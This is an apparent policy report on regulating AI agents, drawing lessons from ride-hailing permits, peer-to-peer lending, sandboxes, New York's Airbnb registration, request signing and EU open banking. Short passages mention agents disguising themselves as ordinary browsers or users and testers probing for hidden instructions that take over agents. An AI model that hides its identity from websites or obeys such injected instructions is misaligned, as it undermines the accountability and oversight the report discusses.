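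App stores can stop new users more easily than existing ones. In February 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot disappeared from South Korean app stores after the country's data protection authority raised concerns, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained available. Removing an app from stores would do even less against OpenClaw, which users can install on a computer without an app store. China has more control over phones with built-in agents, such as the Doubao phone, because they need network approval.

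Regulators may do best to focus on the businesses that install or host OpenClaw for other people. The queues in China suggest that many users could not set it up themselves, and these users are probably also the least able to judge its risks. A regulator could require Tencent and other companies that offer one-click versions to ship them with safer settings, or ban them from offering the software. Skilled users could still install it themselves, so these measures would protect inexperienced users much better than they would stop someone determined to misuse an agent.

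## New licences and supervised trials

Portland and many other places that tried to keep Uber out later licensed it. Ordinary taxi licences did not suit people who drove their own cars for a few hours a week, so officials created a new legal category. Such a category brings a grey-zone business under regulation by defining the service, who needs permission to offer it and what duties come with that permission. A regulator that knows too little to write the duties can start with a supervised trial, in which firms test a product on a limited number of customers.

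### California's category for ride-hailing

In 2012 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousines and other pre-booked cars, ordered Uber, Lyft and their smaller rival SideCar to stop operating and issued each a $20,000 citation. The next year it reached settlements that let all three continue while it wrote rules for them. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) created a category called the "transportation network company", a business whose app lets passengers arrange paid rides in advance with drivers who use their own cars.

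Some of the companies had argued that they were outside the commission's authority. SideCar called itself a technology platform, and both it and Lyft said that passengers' payments were voluntary. In response, the commission cited its 1965 ruling on a skating-rink owner who wanted to drive customers to the rink. Under that ruling, even a free ride counts as paid transport if it benefits the business, and the apps gained from carrying more people.

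The rides also had to count as pre-booked, because only taxis may pick up people who hail them in the street. Washington State required at least 15 minutes between the booking and the ride. California set no minimum and accepted a request through the app as a booking, however close the car was. The apps could therefore compete directly with taxis under separate rules.

San Francisco's transport agency had told the commission how regulators protected taxi and limousine passengers. The new rules covered much of the same ground but left more to the companies:

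| Subject | Taxi and limousine rules, according to the agency | Ride-hailing rules of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | Background checks | The company checks the past seven years |
| Drugs and alcohol | Tests for drivers | The company suspends a driver after a complaint and investigates |
| Training | Local geography, road safety, customer service | A programme that the company designs and files with the commission |
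| Vehicles | Age and mileage limits, professional inspections | A yearly 19-point inspection, which the company may do itself |
| Fares | Rules on transparent pricing | None |

The company held the permit, so its drivers did not each need one. It had to carry $1 million of insurance per incident, pay the commission a third of one per cent of its Californian revenue, and report every year on accidents, refused rides and requests for wheelchair-accessible cars. It did not have to prove that the public needed another service, and the rules put no limit on the number of cars.

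Hansu Kim, who ran a San Francisco taxi company, objected that ride-sharing was a commercial business and "the rules for commercial vehicles need to apply", according to Associated Press' *California adopts car-sharing service regulations* (2013). The commissioners still approved the rules unanimously. The Next Web's *California becomes first state to regulate ride-sharing services* (2013) predicted that other states would follow. Colorado passed the first state statute in 2014, and nearly every state had a ride-hailing law by the end of 2017.

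The new permit gave the CPUC a way to punish Uber without banning its service. In its *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016), the CPUC ruled that an Uber subsidiary had broken the 2013 rules and should have its licence suspended. Uber had left data on refused rides and accessible cars out of its yearly reports. It paid a $7.6 million penalty and kept operating.

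It is harder to tell whether the rules made rides safer. Until 2020, the commission let companies file their reports confidentially by default. In 2015, prosecutors in San Francisco and Los Angeles said Uber's background checks had missed the criminal records of 25 drivers. The rules and the service have lasted, although SideCar closed at the end of 2015 because it could not match its rivals' spending.

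### Terms that suited the first companies

The commission drew its rules partly from its earlier settlements with Uber, Lyft and SideCar. When it published a draft in July 2013, Uber's *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) welcomed safeguards that would make every company do "just as uberX has done from the start". A permit like this requires few changes from the first companies but can shut out a later one with a different design. This permit did not let a company own the cars, so a rival that wanted to run its own fleet needed another kind of licence.

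Uber had argued that the commission had no authority over it, so it did not get everything it wanted. But the duties it later broke were reporting duties, which were new to its business. Firms may comply most readily with the parts of a new licence that describe what they already do. If so, a regulator should focus its inspections on the other parts.

### How Prosper's loans became securities

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put online lending between individuals into an existing category instead of creating a new one. Prosper, which opened around the start of 2006, ran auctions for personal loans of $1,000 to $25,000. A borrower posted the highest interest rate they would pay, and lenders bid to fund parts of the loan at lower rates. A partner bank then made the loan, and Prosper divided the right to repayment among the lenders as notes. Prosper gave each borrower a credit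 grade but did not check their job or income. Soon after the launch, Prosper asked the SEC to confirm that it would not take action, but the company later withdrew the request and kept operating.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2008) found that Prosper's notes were securities and that Prosper had broken the law by selling them without registration. It relied on two Supreme Court tests. Under the Howey test, a deal is an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Prosper's lenders did not know who the borrowers were, so they depended on Prosper to collect their money. The Reves test distinguishes notes that resemble investments from everyday loan documents, partly by whether other rules already protect the buyer. The SEC found no suitable protection for Prosper's lenders, for instance against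 borrowers who lied about their income.

Prosper accepted the order without admitting the findings. It also agreed to pay state regulators $1 million, according to their association's announcement, *Prosper Marketplace Inc. Enters Settlement With State Securities Regulators* (NASAA, 2008). It had stopped selling notes the month before the order and resumed nine months later as a registered seller.

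GAO's *Person-To-Person Lending* (2011), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, tracked the market. Prosper arranged about $5 million of loans a month before the pause and about $2 million from its return until the end of 2010. To register, its rival LendingClub stopped selling notes before the SEC acted against Prosper, and it lent its own money while it registered. Its lending rose from roughly $1.5 million a month to $7.6 million. Smaller companies did worse. Loanio sold its software while it waited for approval, and Pertuity Direct closed in 2009. In April 2011, residents of 20 states could not lend through either of the two large platforms because neither had registered there.

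In return, Prosper and LendingClub had to file the details of every loan with the SEC, and lenders who lost money could sue over false statements in those filings. The SEC did not inspect the companies' lending or judge whether the notes were a good investment. Its staff and the companies agreed that lenders were unlikely to read the filings before investing. Kentucky and Oregon also capped what each lender could invest at 10% of their net worth, but the companies only had to ask lenders to confirm that they met the limit.

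Registration also created risks. GAO found that strangers might be able to identify some borrowers from the public filings. Lenders now held notes that Prosper itself had issued, so their claims would be uncertain if Prosper went bankrupt.

More than a third of the loans that Prosper arranged before it returned in July 2009 ended in default. Later loans did much better, but Prosper had also tightened its standards and ended the auctions, so registration doesn't fully explain the improvement. The clearest benefit of registration came in 2019, when the SEC penalised Prosper for overstating returns to tens of thousands of investors for almost two years (*Silicon Valley Company Settles Fraud Charge for Misstating Returns to Investors*). The SEC could use the same anti-fraud law that applies to other sellers of securities. The legal treatment has lasted better than the original service, since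 LendingClub stopped selling notes to individuals at the end of 2020.

### How the UK sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product on real customers, within limits and under a regulator's supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in 2016. Applicants had to show that their product fell within the FCA's field, that it was genuinely new and could benefit consumers, that they needed a live test, and that they were ready to run one. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applications it received in the first two rounds.

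*Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci, 2018) describes the default limits on a supervised test. A test runs for three to six months, with enough customers to produce useful statistics. The firm must tell those customers about the test and any compensation they could receive. Firms that needed a licence usually got a restricted one that covered only the test. The FCA could also relax some of its own rules for a firm, but not those of other bodies.

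Each firm had to plan how it would end the test without stranding its customers, and send the FCA a final report afterwards. It could then ask the FCA to lift the restrictions on its licence, or it could change or drop the product. About 90% of the firms that tested in the first round continued towards a wider launch.

### What sandbox studies measure

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the UK sandbox. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, so a firm with a 10% chance in a given period would go to 15%. Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

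Such figures are hard to interpret because the FCA chose firms that were innovative and ready to launch, qualities that investors also look for. A simple comparison with other startups, such as the one in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, an earlier version of the study, could overstate the sandbox's effect by including success that these firms would have had anyway. Cornelli and colleagues therefore also compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that entered in later rounds. This comparison is fairer because the FCA eventually chose both groups. It deals with much of the selection problem but not with timing. If firms tend to apply when they are about to look for investors, their funding would rise after entry even if the sandbox had no effect.

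The earlier version suggests that the sandbox helps by reducing regulatory uncertainty and giving investors better information about a firm. Better information could simply move money from other startups to those the FCA picked. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) offers some evidence against this, because it found benefits that spread beyond the participating firms. By 2022, 57 countries had sandboxes.

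Capital, survival and patents are all outcomes for firms, and they do not show whether sandboxes reduced customers' losses. A company can attract investors while its customers do badly. In 2010 Prosper's chief executive said the median return for people who had lent before the 2008 pause was −3.2%.

A small trial is also a poor way to find rare harms. Suppose a product seriously harms one customer in 1,000, and a firm tests it on 500 people. The test has a 61% chance of finding no cases. If 10 million people then use the product, about 10,000 will be seriously harmed. A regulator can learn from a small trial whether customers understand a product and whether it often fails, but it needs reports from the full launch to find rare harms.

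### China's three classes of decision

In May 2026, three Chinese regulators issued guidelines on agents, formally called Implementation Opinions, that distinguish between decisions only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with authorisation, and decisions it may make by itself. The clause on these classes does not assign particular actions to any of them, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. An agent buying a train ticket could presumably compare trains by itself and pay only with authorisation, but the Opinions leave that to later rules or to the companies.

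They also state that users must keep the final say over what an agent does autonomously. That works for a draft email, which the user can delete, but is harder to apply to a non-refundable fare that the agent bought overnight, unless having the final say means setting limits beforehand.

The Opinions also sort agents by risk. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's own regulator decide where companies may use agents. They can require companies to file their agents with the authorities, test them and recall faulty ones. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely mainly on companies' own assessments, reporting and industry self-regulation. Shopping appears in neither group. A shopping agent that only compares prices looks low-risk, but one that also makes payments is closer to finance, where the stricter measures are more likely to apply.

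The Opinions are a policy document, and most of their force depends on laws and technical standards that officials have yet to write. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners cited in the briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks they support the government's wider "AI+" programme, which aims for new devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. On this reading, the Opinions mainly give local governments, state-owned companies and large platforms rules for trials and rollouts. Under many clauses, officials should "explore" or "encourage" measures such as a platform for registering agents.

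A company that ignores the three classes may therefore face no direct penalty yet. The network approval that agent phones need is much more binding. Geopolitechs describes the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". ByteDance did something similar with its first phone, but now the government has accepted in advance that deployment comes first.

### How the EU AI Act applies to agents

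The EU's AI Act works somewhat like a licensing scheme for systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling such a system, its provider must assess the risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the Act's requirements. In many cases the provider checks compliance itself.

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that certain EU safety laws already cover, or because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. The list covers choosing between job applicants but not buying groceries. A general-purpose agent can do both, so its legal status depends heavily on what its provider says it is for.

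Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would make it harder for general-purpose systems to avoid being classed as high-risk. A system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The guidelines could bring many agents into the high-risk category, or lead their providers to block some uses.

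The Act also divides duties among the company that makes the AI model, the company that builds a system on it and the organisation that uses the system. Someone who uses an agent for private errands has none of these duties. If a recruitment firm turns a general agent into a tool for screening applicants, the firm takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help the firm comply, unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

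Some of the duties are hard to apply to agents. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which is easy enough to measure for software that sorts images into known categories. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many tasks given to agents have no single correct answer. If an agent books the cheapest train on Friday morning and it leaves at 5.40, whether the choice was accurate depends on whether the user minds leaving that early.

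The rules for AI models are further along and have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models can use a voluntary code as a guide to compliance. Under the code, they should test a model together with the tools it would use as an agent, and assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The rules do not cover problems as small as a wrong booking.

High-risk duties will start in December 2027 for the eight listed areas and in August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law. The EU approved these later dates in June 2026. A company that launched a high-risk agent in Europe in December 2026 could operate it for at least a year before the duties began, which is much longer than Muse took to reach its first 10 million accounts.

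### Singapore's framework and the first trials

In January 2026, Singapore published a framework specifically for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit the data and tools an agent can reach, and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval, such as payments and other actions that are hard to undo. It also recommends testing how an agent carries out a whole task, releasing it gradually and monitoring it afterwards. It warns that people who approve too many requests stop reading them. The framework is voluntary and adds no penalties, but organisations remain responsible for their agents under existing law.

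This advice is more specific about agents than the EU's AI Act, and officials can update it quickly. It will probably be most useful for companies that already want to be careful. A company that gains by moving first has little reason to slow down for a voluntary framework unless business customers or insurers insist on it.

Singapore has also run a scheme since 2025 that pairs companies using AI, including agents, with specialist testers who look for problems such as leaks of private data and hidden instructions that could take over an agent. In Britain, the FCA began live tests of financial firms' AI systems in late 2025. Both schemes offer advice and testing but do not exempt firms from the law.

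Utah can agree to relax particular rules for a company while it tests an AI product. In January 2026 it let a health company, Doctronic, use AI to renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors first had to review 250 renewals in each class of medicine. This gives the trial a clear point at which supervision loosens, which many sandboxes lack. But 250 renewals without a mistake would still be consistent with an error rate of about 1.2%, so the state would need to keep checking after doctors stopped reviewing every renewal.

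### The limits of a trial for shopping agents

Utah could grant Doctronic the exemption it needed from state rules, but a shopping agent's main obstacle is often a private company. A financial regulator's sandbox could not have made Amazon admit Muse or protected Meta from a CFAA claim. A trial with volunteer shops would avoid this problem but reveal little about what happens on sites that object. A government would need the power to open those sites to agents to test that, as banking regulators did with customer accounts.

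A trial would be more useful for questions inside a regulator's own field. A financial regulator could give one group of users an agent with a spending cap and another group an agent that asks before every payment, then compare the number of wrong purchases, refunds and people who kept using each agent. This would also provide the evidence on consumer harm that the sandbox studies lack.

If a licence followed, the largest companies could obtain it most easily. Meta can pay for months of testing and paperwork that a programmer who gives away an agent could not afford. Prosper and LendingClub survived registration, while smaller lending platforms closed. Companies that deploy first can also shape the technical terms, as ByteDance did when China's industry ministry adopted the central idea of its protocol, though that rule also gave ByteDance's opponents something they wanted.

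Regulators can reduce the risk by specifying results, such as a working stop button and a record of every purchase, and leaving the method to each company. They can also make the first licences short. California planned a public review one year after its ride-hailing rules took effect, and the CPUC's *Proposed Decision on Phase II Issues* later set out to clarify and expand those rules. But the permits did not depend on that review, so it put less pressure on Uber than London's short licences did.

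## Registration and identification

London's short-term licences gave the city power over Uber because it knew which company had to reapply and show that it should keep its licence. New York had no list of the people who let their flats to tourists, so for years its rental rules had little effect.

### Why New York could not enforce its rental rules

Since the late 1960s, New York City has allowed paid stays of under 30 days in an ordinary home only if the permanent occupant is also there, with no more than two guests. But a flat full of tourists looks like any other from the street, and Airbnb gave guests the exact address only after they had booked. An inspector had to find the flat, persuade someone to open the door and prove that the guests were paying. Philadelphia is also limited in how quickly it can spot illegal listings, because it relies mainly on platforms' reports and on complaints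 handled by a small staff, according to the Philadelphia Controller's Office report *Short-Term Rentals in Philadelphia*.

Larger fines helped a little. In 2016 New York State began fining hosts up to $7,500 for advertising an entire empty flat for a short stay. According to research described in UCLA Anderson Review's *What Happens at Hotels When Laws Restrict Airbnbs?*, hotel revenue then grew 3.5% more in areas with such restrictions than in areas without them, so some hosts had probably stopped offering short stays. But New York City estimated that by 2018 hosts were using as many as 18,000 homes as illegal short-term rentals.

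### How Local Law 18 works

New York City adopted Local Law 18 in January 2022 and began enforcing it on 5 September 2023. To register, a host must apply to the city's Office of Special Enforcement with proof of identity and proof that they live permanently in the home. The office refuses rent-regulated flats and homes in any building that its owner has put on a list of prohibited buildings. A platform such as Airbnb must check the host's registration against the city's system before processing a booking, and may not process it if the registration is not valid.

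Short-term Airbnb listings in New York City fell by about 88%, from almost 13,000 to around 1,600, according to *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?*, an analysis from summer 2026. Airbnb puts the drop at about 92% in *New report finds NYC’s short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs*. Some of the early drop affected people who were entitled to host. A week before enforcement began, the city had approved 257 of 3,250 applications, and its enforcement office had filled less than half of its budgeted posts, Fortune (2023) reported. By June 2026, more than 3,500 hosts had active registrations, according to the New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*.

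The city has also resisted pressure to relax the law. In 2026 City Council leaders refused Airbnb's request for a two-month pause during the football World Cup. In December the mayor's administration rejected another request from Airbnb's chief executive, as Chu (2026) reported in *Mamdani’s admin shuts down Airbnb CEO’s comeback push*.

### Rents and hotel prices

Supporters of the law hoped it would return flats to long-term tenants and lower rents. By January 2024, 44% of the affected listings had left Airbnb and 42% had switched to stays of at least 30 nights, which the law does not cover. *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?* compared rents in neighbourhoods that had many Airbnbs with rents in those that had few. It estimates that the typical renter saved $52 a year, with a plausible range from paying $71 more to saving $175. This method would miss any effect that spread evenly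 across the city, but a large effect was unlikely because short-term rentals made up only 0.59% of the city's rental homes. In Santa Monica, California, a similar law cut listings of entire homes by 60%, and Chaves Fonseca, in *Short-Term Rentals and Residential Rents*, found no evidence that it changed rents either.

*Homes, Not Hotels* (Stein, Mironova and colleagues, 2025), which defends the law, argues that letting hosts rent out homes while they are away would raise the price of one- and two-unit houses and push up rents. Evidence from the first three years neither confirms nor refutes this forecast.

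The effect on hotels is clearer. In the 18 months after enforcement began, the law raised average room rates by $14 to $19 a night, according to a study summarised in Clemson University's *Two Ph.D. students published* (2025). A visitor who stays three nights pays roughly as much extra as a renter saves in a year, if renters save anything. The study also found that the hotel industry played a central role in campaigning for the law. Hosts in poorer areas also bore some of the cost. In the poorest fifth of postcodes, losing a listing cost a host almost six months of the local median income, compared with about two months in the richest fifth.

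### Listings that change after approval

Hosts have gotten around the check by registering for a legal stay with the host present, then editing the listing to offer the whole flat or take more guests. In spring 2026 the city reviewed some of the approved listings and found that 27% were offering illegal stays, up from 20% ten months earlier, according to Skift's *NYC Finds 27% of Approved Short-Term Rental Listings Are Now Illegal*. In one lawsuit, the city alleges that a landlord and his associates used false documents to obtain six registrations and took more than $1.3 million from about 1,400 illegal rentals (New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New York City Sues Landlord*).

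According to the city, Airbnb checks registrations as the law requires, but no law makes it stop hosts from changing their listings afterwards. Even so, 27% of the remaining listings is at most about a thousand. An office with a few dozen staff can pursue that many one by one, but not 18,000.

### Why it worked better to make platforms check

Under the new system, a listing earns nothing until the city approves it, whereas illegal listings used to earn money until an inspector found them. The city also had far fewer organisations to supervise, because a handful of platforms handled most bookings and already knew each flat's address, dates and price.

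Chicago is a better test of how much enforcement depends on platforms, because it passed its rules in June 2016 but received platforms' data only from March 2017. In *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation*, Jin, Wagman and Zhong (2024) compared the city with three others. Chicago's active listings fell by 16.4% over two years, but the effect was statistically significant only once the data arrived. Until then, the rules mostly affected smaller hosts. People who let one or two properties began to withdraw as soon as the law passed, while hosts with three or more carried on until the city could see their bookings.

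Data alone may not be enough if the platform has no reason to act on it. In June 2026 Chicago sued Airbnb, alleging that it had deliberately failed to keep unlawful rentals off its site, including those of a host accused of more than 200 violations (Whalen, 2026, *Chicago sues Airbnb and host who allegedly violated short-term rental ordinance*).

Since 20 May 2026, EU Regulation 2024/1028 has required short-term rental platforms to report each listing's address, registration number, web link, nights booked and guest numbers every month. The data goes to a single digital entry point in each country, where authorities can compare it with their registers. National and local governments still decide how much short-term letting to allow. Wahi (2026) argues in *1 in 4 Approved NYC Airbnbs Now Operates Illegally* that such a system reveals violations that New York has to investigate to find. It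 should catch a host who takes five guests where the limit is two, but it cannot show whether the host slept at home. The system is too new for good evidence on compliance.

### What a website sees when an agent visits

Websites have much the same problem with agents as New York had with flats. Suppose an agent opens the rail company's site to find the Friday train to Lyon. Its request includes an internet address, the name of the page and several lines of technical information called headers. If the user is logged in, the request also includes a cookie, a short piece of text that links the visit to the customer's account. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the request comes from a data centre, which suggests that it may be automated. If the agent runs in the user's own browser, the request comes from the user's home connection with the user's cookie, so it looks to the rail company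 like a request from an ordinary customer.

Developers choose the name their software gives in one of these headers, the user-agent string, and nothing in the system verifies it. A data-collecting program can identify itself as Google's search crawler, and an agent can identify itself as Chrome, as Perplexity's did. An agent may do this for innocent reasons, since many run on Chromium, the open-source software on which Chrome is based, and some pages display properly only in browsers they recognise. A website can also check a visitor's internet address against a list that the agent's company publishes, but many agents run on rented cloud servers whose addresses are hard to tie to one company.

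### How an agent can sign its requests

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a way to replace the unchecked name with proof. Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their method, usually called Web Bot Auth, has four steps:

1. The agent's provider creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
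2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting and the web address of the public key, and it has an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key could have produced it.
4. The site decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down or block it.

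The rail company then knows which web address is linked to the request, but not whether the agent's provider is honest or whether the customer authorised a purchase. A thief who copies a signed request may be able to reuse the signature. A signature that covers only the site's name works for any page on that site until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. An agent can also sign the exact page and the contents of an order, but their draft does not require this.

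Card networks are adding credentials for agents that make purchases. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the customer's card number with a token, a stand-in number tied to one agent and to limits the customer sets. The network can then recognise that an agent is paying and refuse a purchase outside those limits. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed requests so a shop can recognise an approved agent before it reaches the checkout. Neither scheme covers an agent that types in an ordinary card number.

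### Who signs so far

Cloudflare added signed requests to its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025, according to Crawlbase (2026), which sells web-scraping services. *Verify an AI Agent*, a technical guide, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also use the method in their products. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had taken up the method, but the specification was still a draft.

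The share of agent traffic that carries a signature may still be small. Muse accounts for most agent requests in HUMAN's figures, and Amazon says Muse does not identify itself.

### Hadfield's register of agents

An agent's signature leads to a web address, but a shop trying to recover its money needs a person or company to sue. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a public register of autonomous agents modelled on company registers. A company register lists an address for legal papers and a person authorised to receive them, so someone with a claim does not have to track down the company's shareholders. An agent's entry would similarly give it a lasting identity and name the person or business responsible for it.

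Hadfield leaves legislators to choose who is responsible for an agent, which could be the user who sent it or the developer that supplies its AI model. Eventually the law might treat agents, like companies, as legal persons that can own property and be sued in their own name. An agent would then need assets or insurance to pay any claims.

Naming someone in a register does not ensure that a court will hold them liable. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the law rarely holds people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. A user who tells an agent to make $1 million may have no reliable way to stop it from signing a bad contract. Legislators would therefore need new liability rules as well as a register.

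Hadfield suggests enforcing registration by requiring businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, much as New York requires platforms to check a host's. If the authorities revoked the registration, law-abiding businesses would have to stop dealing with the agent, and it would quickly lose its commercial value. New York's altered listings suggest that checking registration alone may not be enough. A company could register an agent that only compares prices, then update it to make purchases, and the check would not reveal the change.

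The register would probably be most useful when an agent negotiates with strangers, for example by emailing suppliers. A shop usually has the customer's name, address and card details already, but it may not know who made the agent, which matters if the same fault affects thousands of orders.

### Would users lose their privacy?

A badly designed register could compromise users' privacy. New York's public data on hosts includes the address, unit number and map coordinates of each registered home, according to the city code published by American Legal Publishing. A similar list of people who use agents would give strangers far more information than they need. If every user's agent also had its own key, websites could recognise the same person across sites even when they had not logged in.

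Registering the provider instead of each user would avoid most of this. Meta could sign Muse's requests with the same key for all its users, and a court could order it to identify one of them in a dispute. Car number plates work similarly, since other drivers can report a plate without learning the owner's name. Provider registration offers less protection to someone who runs OpenClaw with a personal key, because that key identifies one person.

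### Agents that never register

People who run their own agents could decline to register them, and a company could abandon one web address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this, because their method is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

Requiring businesses to check registrations would catch some of the others, but it would work less well than it did in New York. Every short-term booking on Airbnb there needs a valid registration, so a host who leaves it out gets no booking. Websites must also serve human visitors, who have no registration, so an unregistered agent can omit its signature, use its owner's browser and pass for its owner. Shops could prevent this only by making every visitor prove that they were human, which would inconvenience everyone and take away some of their privacy.

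The duty would be easier to apply where businesses already check identities, as banks do when they open accounts. Elsewhere, websites could encourage signing by giving signed agents faster or fuller access. According to Cloudflare's announcement, the makers of Goose, an open-source agent that runs on users' own computers, support signed requests because they help websites trust it. But someone has to keep the private key secret, because if it came with the free code, anyone could copy it and impersonate Goose. The companies that offer one-click versions of OpenClaw could hold the keys and sign for their customers. Even so, a register would do more to resolve mistakes and disputes than to stop fraud.

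### Would identification help rivals block agents?

Agent companies have a commercial reason to stay anonymous, because a site can easily turn away an agent that announces itself. When ByteDance gave app developers a formal way to refuse its phone assistant, 166 apps did so, many of them owned by its competitors. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* adds that Cloudflare's version of signing lets Cloudflare decide which agents get in. In principle, any site can check signatures itself, but a small shop will probably leave that to a company that already filters its traffic.

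Staying anonymous does not guarantee access either, since Amazon blocks Muse anyway. A site that cannot tell careful agents from harmful ones may block both, but signatures would let it admit the careful ones.

These replies are persuasive for a shop that wants agents' business but not for one that competes with them. A signature would only make Amazon's blocking more accurate. New York's registration law benefited hotels, and compulsory identification could benefit incumbent platforms in the same way unless the government also limits their right to refuse agents.

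## Regulated access: from bank screen scraping to AI agents

The European Union has limited banks' right to refuse outside software since 2018. Before then, budgeting and payment apps logged in to bank accounts as the customer, much as many AI agents now do at online shops. The EU required the apps to obtain a licence and identify themselves, and banks to let them in. The United States left access to private contracts. It issued a rule in 2024 but began reconsidering it before any bank had to comply. A bill before the US Senate would give AI agents access to the country's largest websites on terms similar to the EU's.

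### Handing over the password

The budgeting app Mint first relied on Yodlee, a company that stored customers' banking passwords and logged in regularly to scrape their data. The connection could break when a bank redesigned a page or began asking for a one-time code.

Sofort, a German company that started in 2005, also moved money. A shopper at an online store entered their banking PIN and a one-time transaction code on Sofort's page. Sofort's software then logged in to the bank, made the transfer and notified the store that it could send the goods.

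Banks had good security reasons to object. A password cannot be limited to one task, so an app that needed only a balance might also be able to change settings or send money. A company that stored many people's banking passwords was an attractive target for hackers, and a bank could not easily tell its logins from a thief's. In 2016 JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders that outside companies took far more information than they needed and often kept collecting it for years. Plaid, which denied wrongdoing, later paid $58 million to settle a lawsuit that accused it of gathering more data than apps needed and of making its login screens look like the banks' own.

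The apps were also the banks' rivals. Mint earned commission by recommending other companies' credit cards and savings accounts, and Sofort competed with the banks' payment services. German banks' standard terms barred customers from entering their PINs and codes on outside websites. In 2016 Germany's competition authority ruled that these terms illegally restricted competition and were not a necessary part of a consistent security policy.

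Some banks used technical blocks. In November 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were disrupting the flow of data to personal-finance sites. In 2019 a security change at PNC stopped many customers from linking their accounts to the payment app Venmo through Plaid. PNC suggested they use Zelle, a payment service it owns with other banks.

JPMorgan and Mint's owner, Intuit, agreed on a better method in 2017. The customer logs in on the bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then gives the app a token, a digital key that works only for those accounts and that the customer can cancel. The app collects the data through an API, a channel built for software instead of people, and never receives the password. This method dealt with the main security objection but left each bank free to decide which apps to admit and on what terms.

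### What the EU required of apps and banks

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, no longer left banks to decide whether to share account access. It requires them to give licensed third parties access to an account when the customer consents. Such rules are called open banking, and the directive is the best-known example.

Under the directive, a company that only reads accounts needs a fairly light registration, while one that starts payments needs a full licence and at least €50,000 in capital. A company that starts payments may not hold the customer's money or change the payment amount. Both kinds of company need insurance or a similar guarantee, and may use the data only for the service the customer requested.

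Suppose a shopper uses a licensed company to pay a €79 rail fare from a bank account:

1. The company contacts the bank and presents a digital certificate that proves its identity and shows which services it may offer.
2. The bank asks the customer to confirm the payment with two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. The resulting code works only for €79 and only for that rail company.
3. The bank makes the payment and tells the company that it has done so. It must treat the order like one the customer had entered directly.

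If the customer never authorised the payment, the bank refunds it first and can recover the money from the payment company if that company was at fault.

Banks cannot make access depend on a contract, so in practice they cannot charge for the access the directive requires. They can refuse a company only if they have evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, and they must report the refusal to their regulator. Under the technical rules, an app that reads accounts can collect data no more than four times a day when the customer is not using it, unless the bank agrees to more.

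A bank can either build a separate API for licensed companies or let them identify themselves and use the same pages as its customers. If it builds an API, the API must work as well as the bank's own website, and the bank must keep the customer pages available as a fallback unless its regulator is satisfied with the API. Legislators expected banks to be reluctant to build good APIs for competitors, and the fallback meant that a bad API would not shut those competitors out.

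### Results in Europe and the United States

The fallback proved necessary. The technical rules took effect in September 2019, nearly four years after the directive was adopted. Weeks earlier, Germany's financial regulator had declined to exempt any bank from the fallback because the banks' APIs were not ready. In 2020 the European Banking Authority listed obstacles that banks had put in customers' way, such as making them type in their account numbers or prove their identity more often than necessary.

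Britain got working access sooner. In 2017 its competition regulator ordered the nine largest banks to pay for a common technical standard, and the first of them opened their APIs in January 2018, though several were late. Open banking had about 1 million UK users in January 2020 and over 15 million by July 2025. In most of the EU, banks could choose between competing standards, so developers had to build and maintain many different connections to cover several countries.

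Most of the evidence on fraud concerns the two-proof check. European authorities reported in 2024 that card payments with the check had lower fraud rates than those without it. Fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not apply. These figures cover ordinary payments, so they do not show whether licensing the apps reduced fraud.

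Scraping still happens. The directive covers payment accounts but not most savings, investments or pensions, so an app that shows all of a customer's finances may still need the customer's passwords for some accounts.

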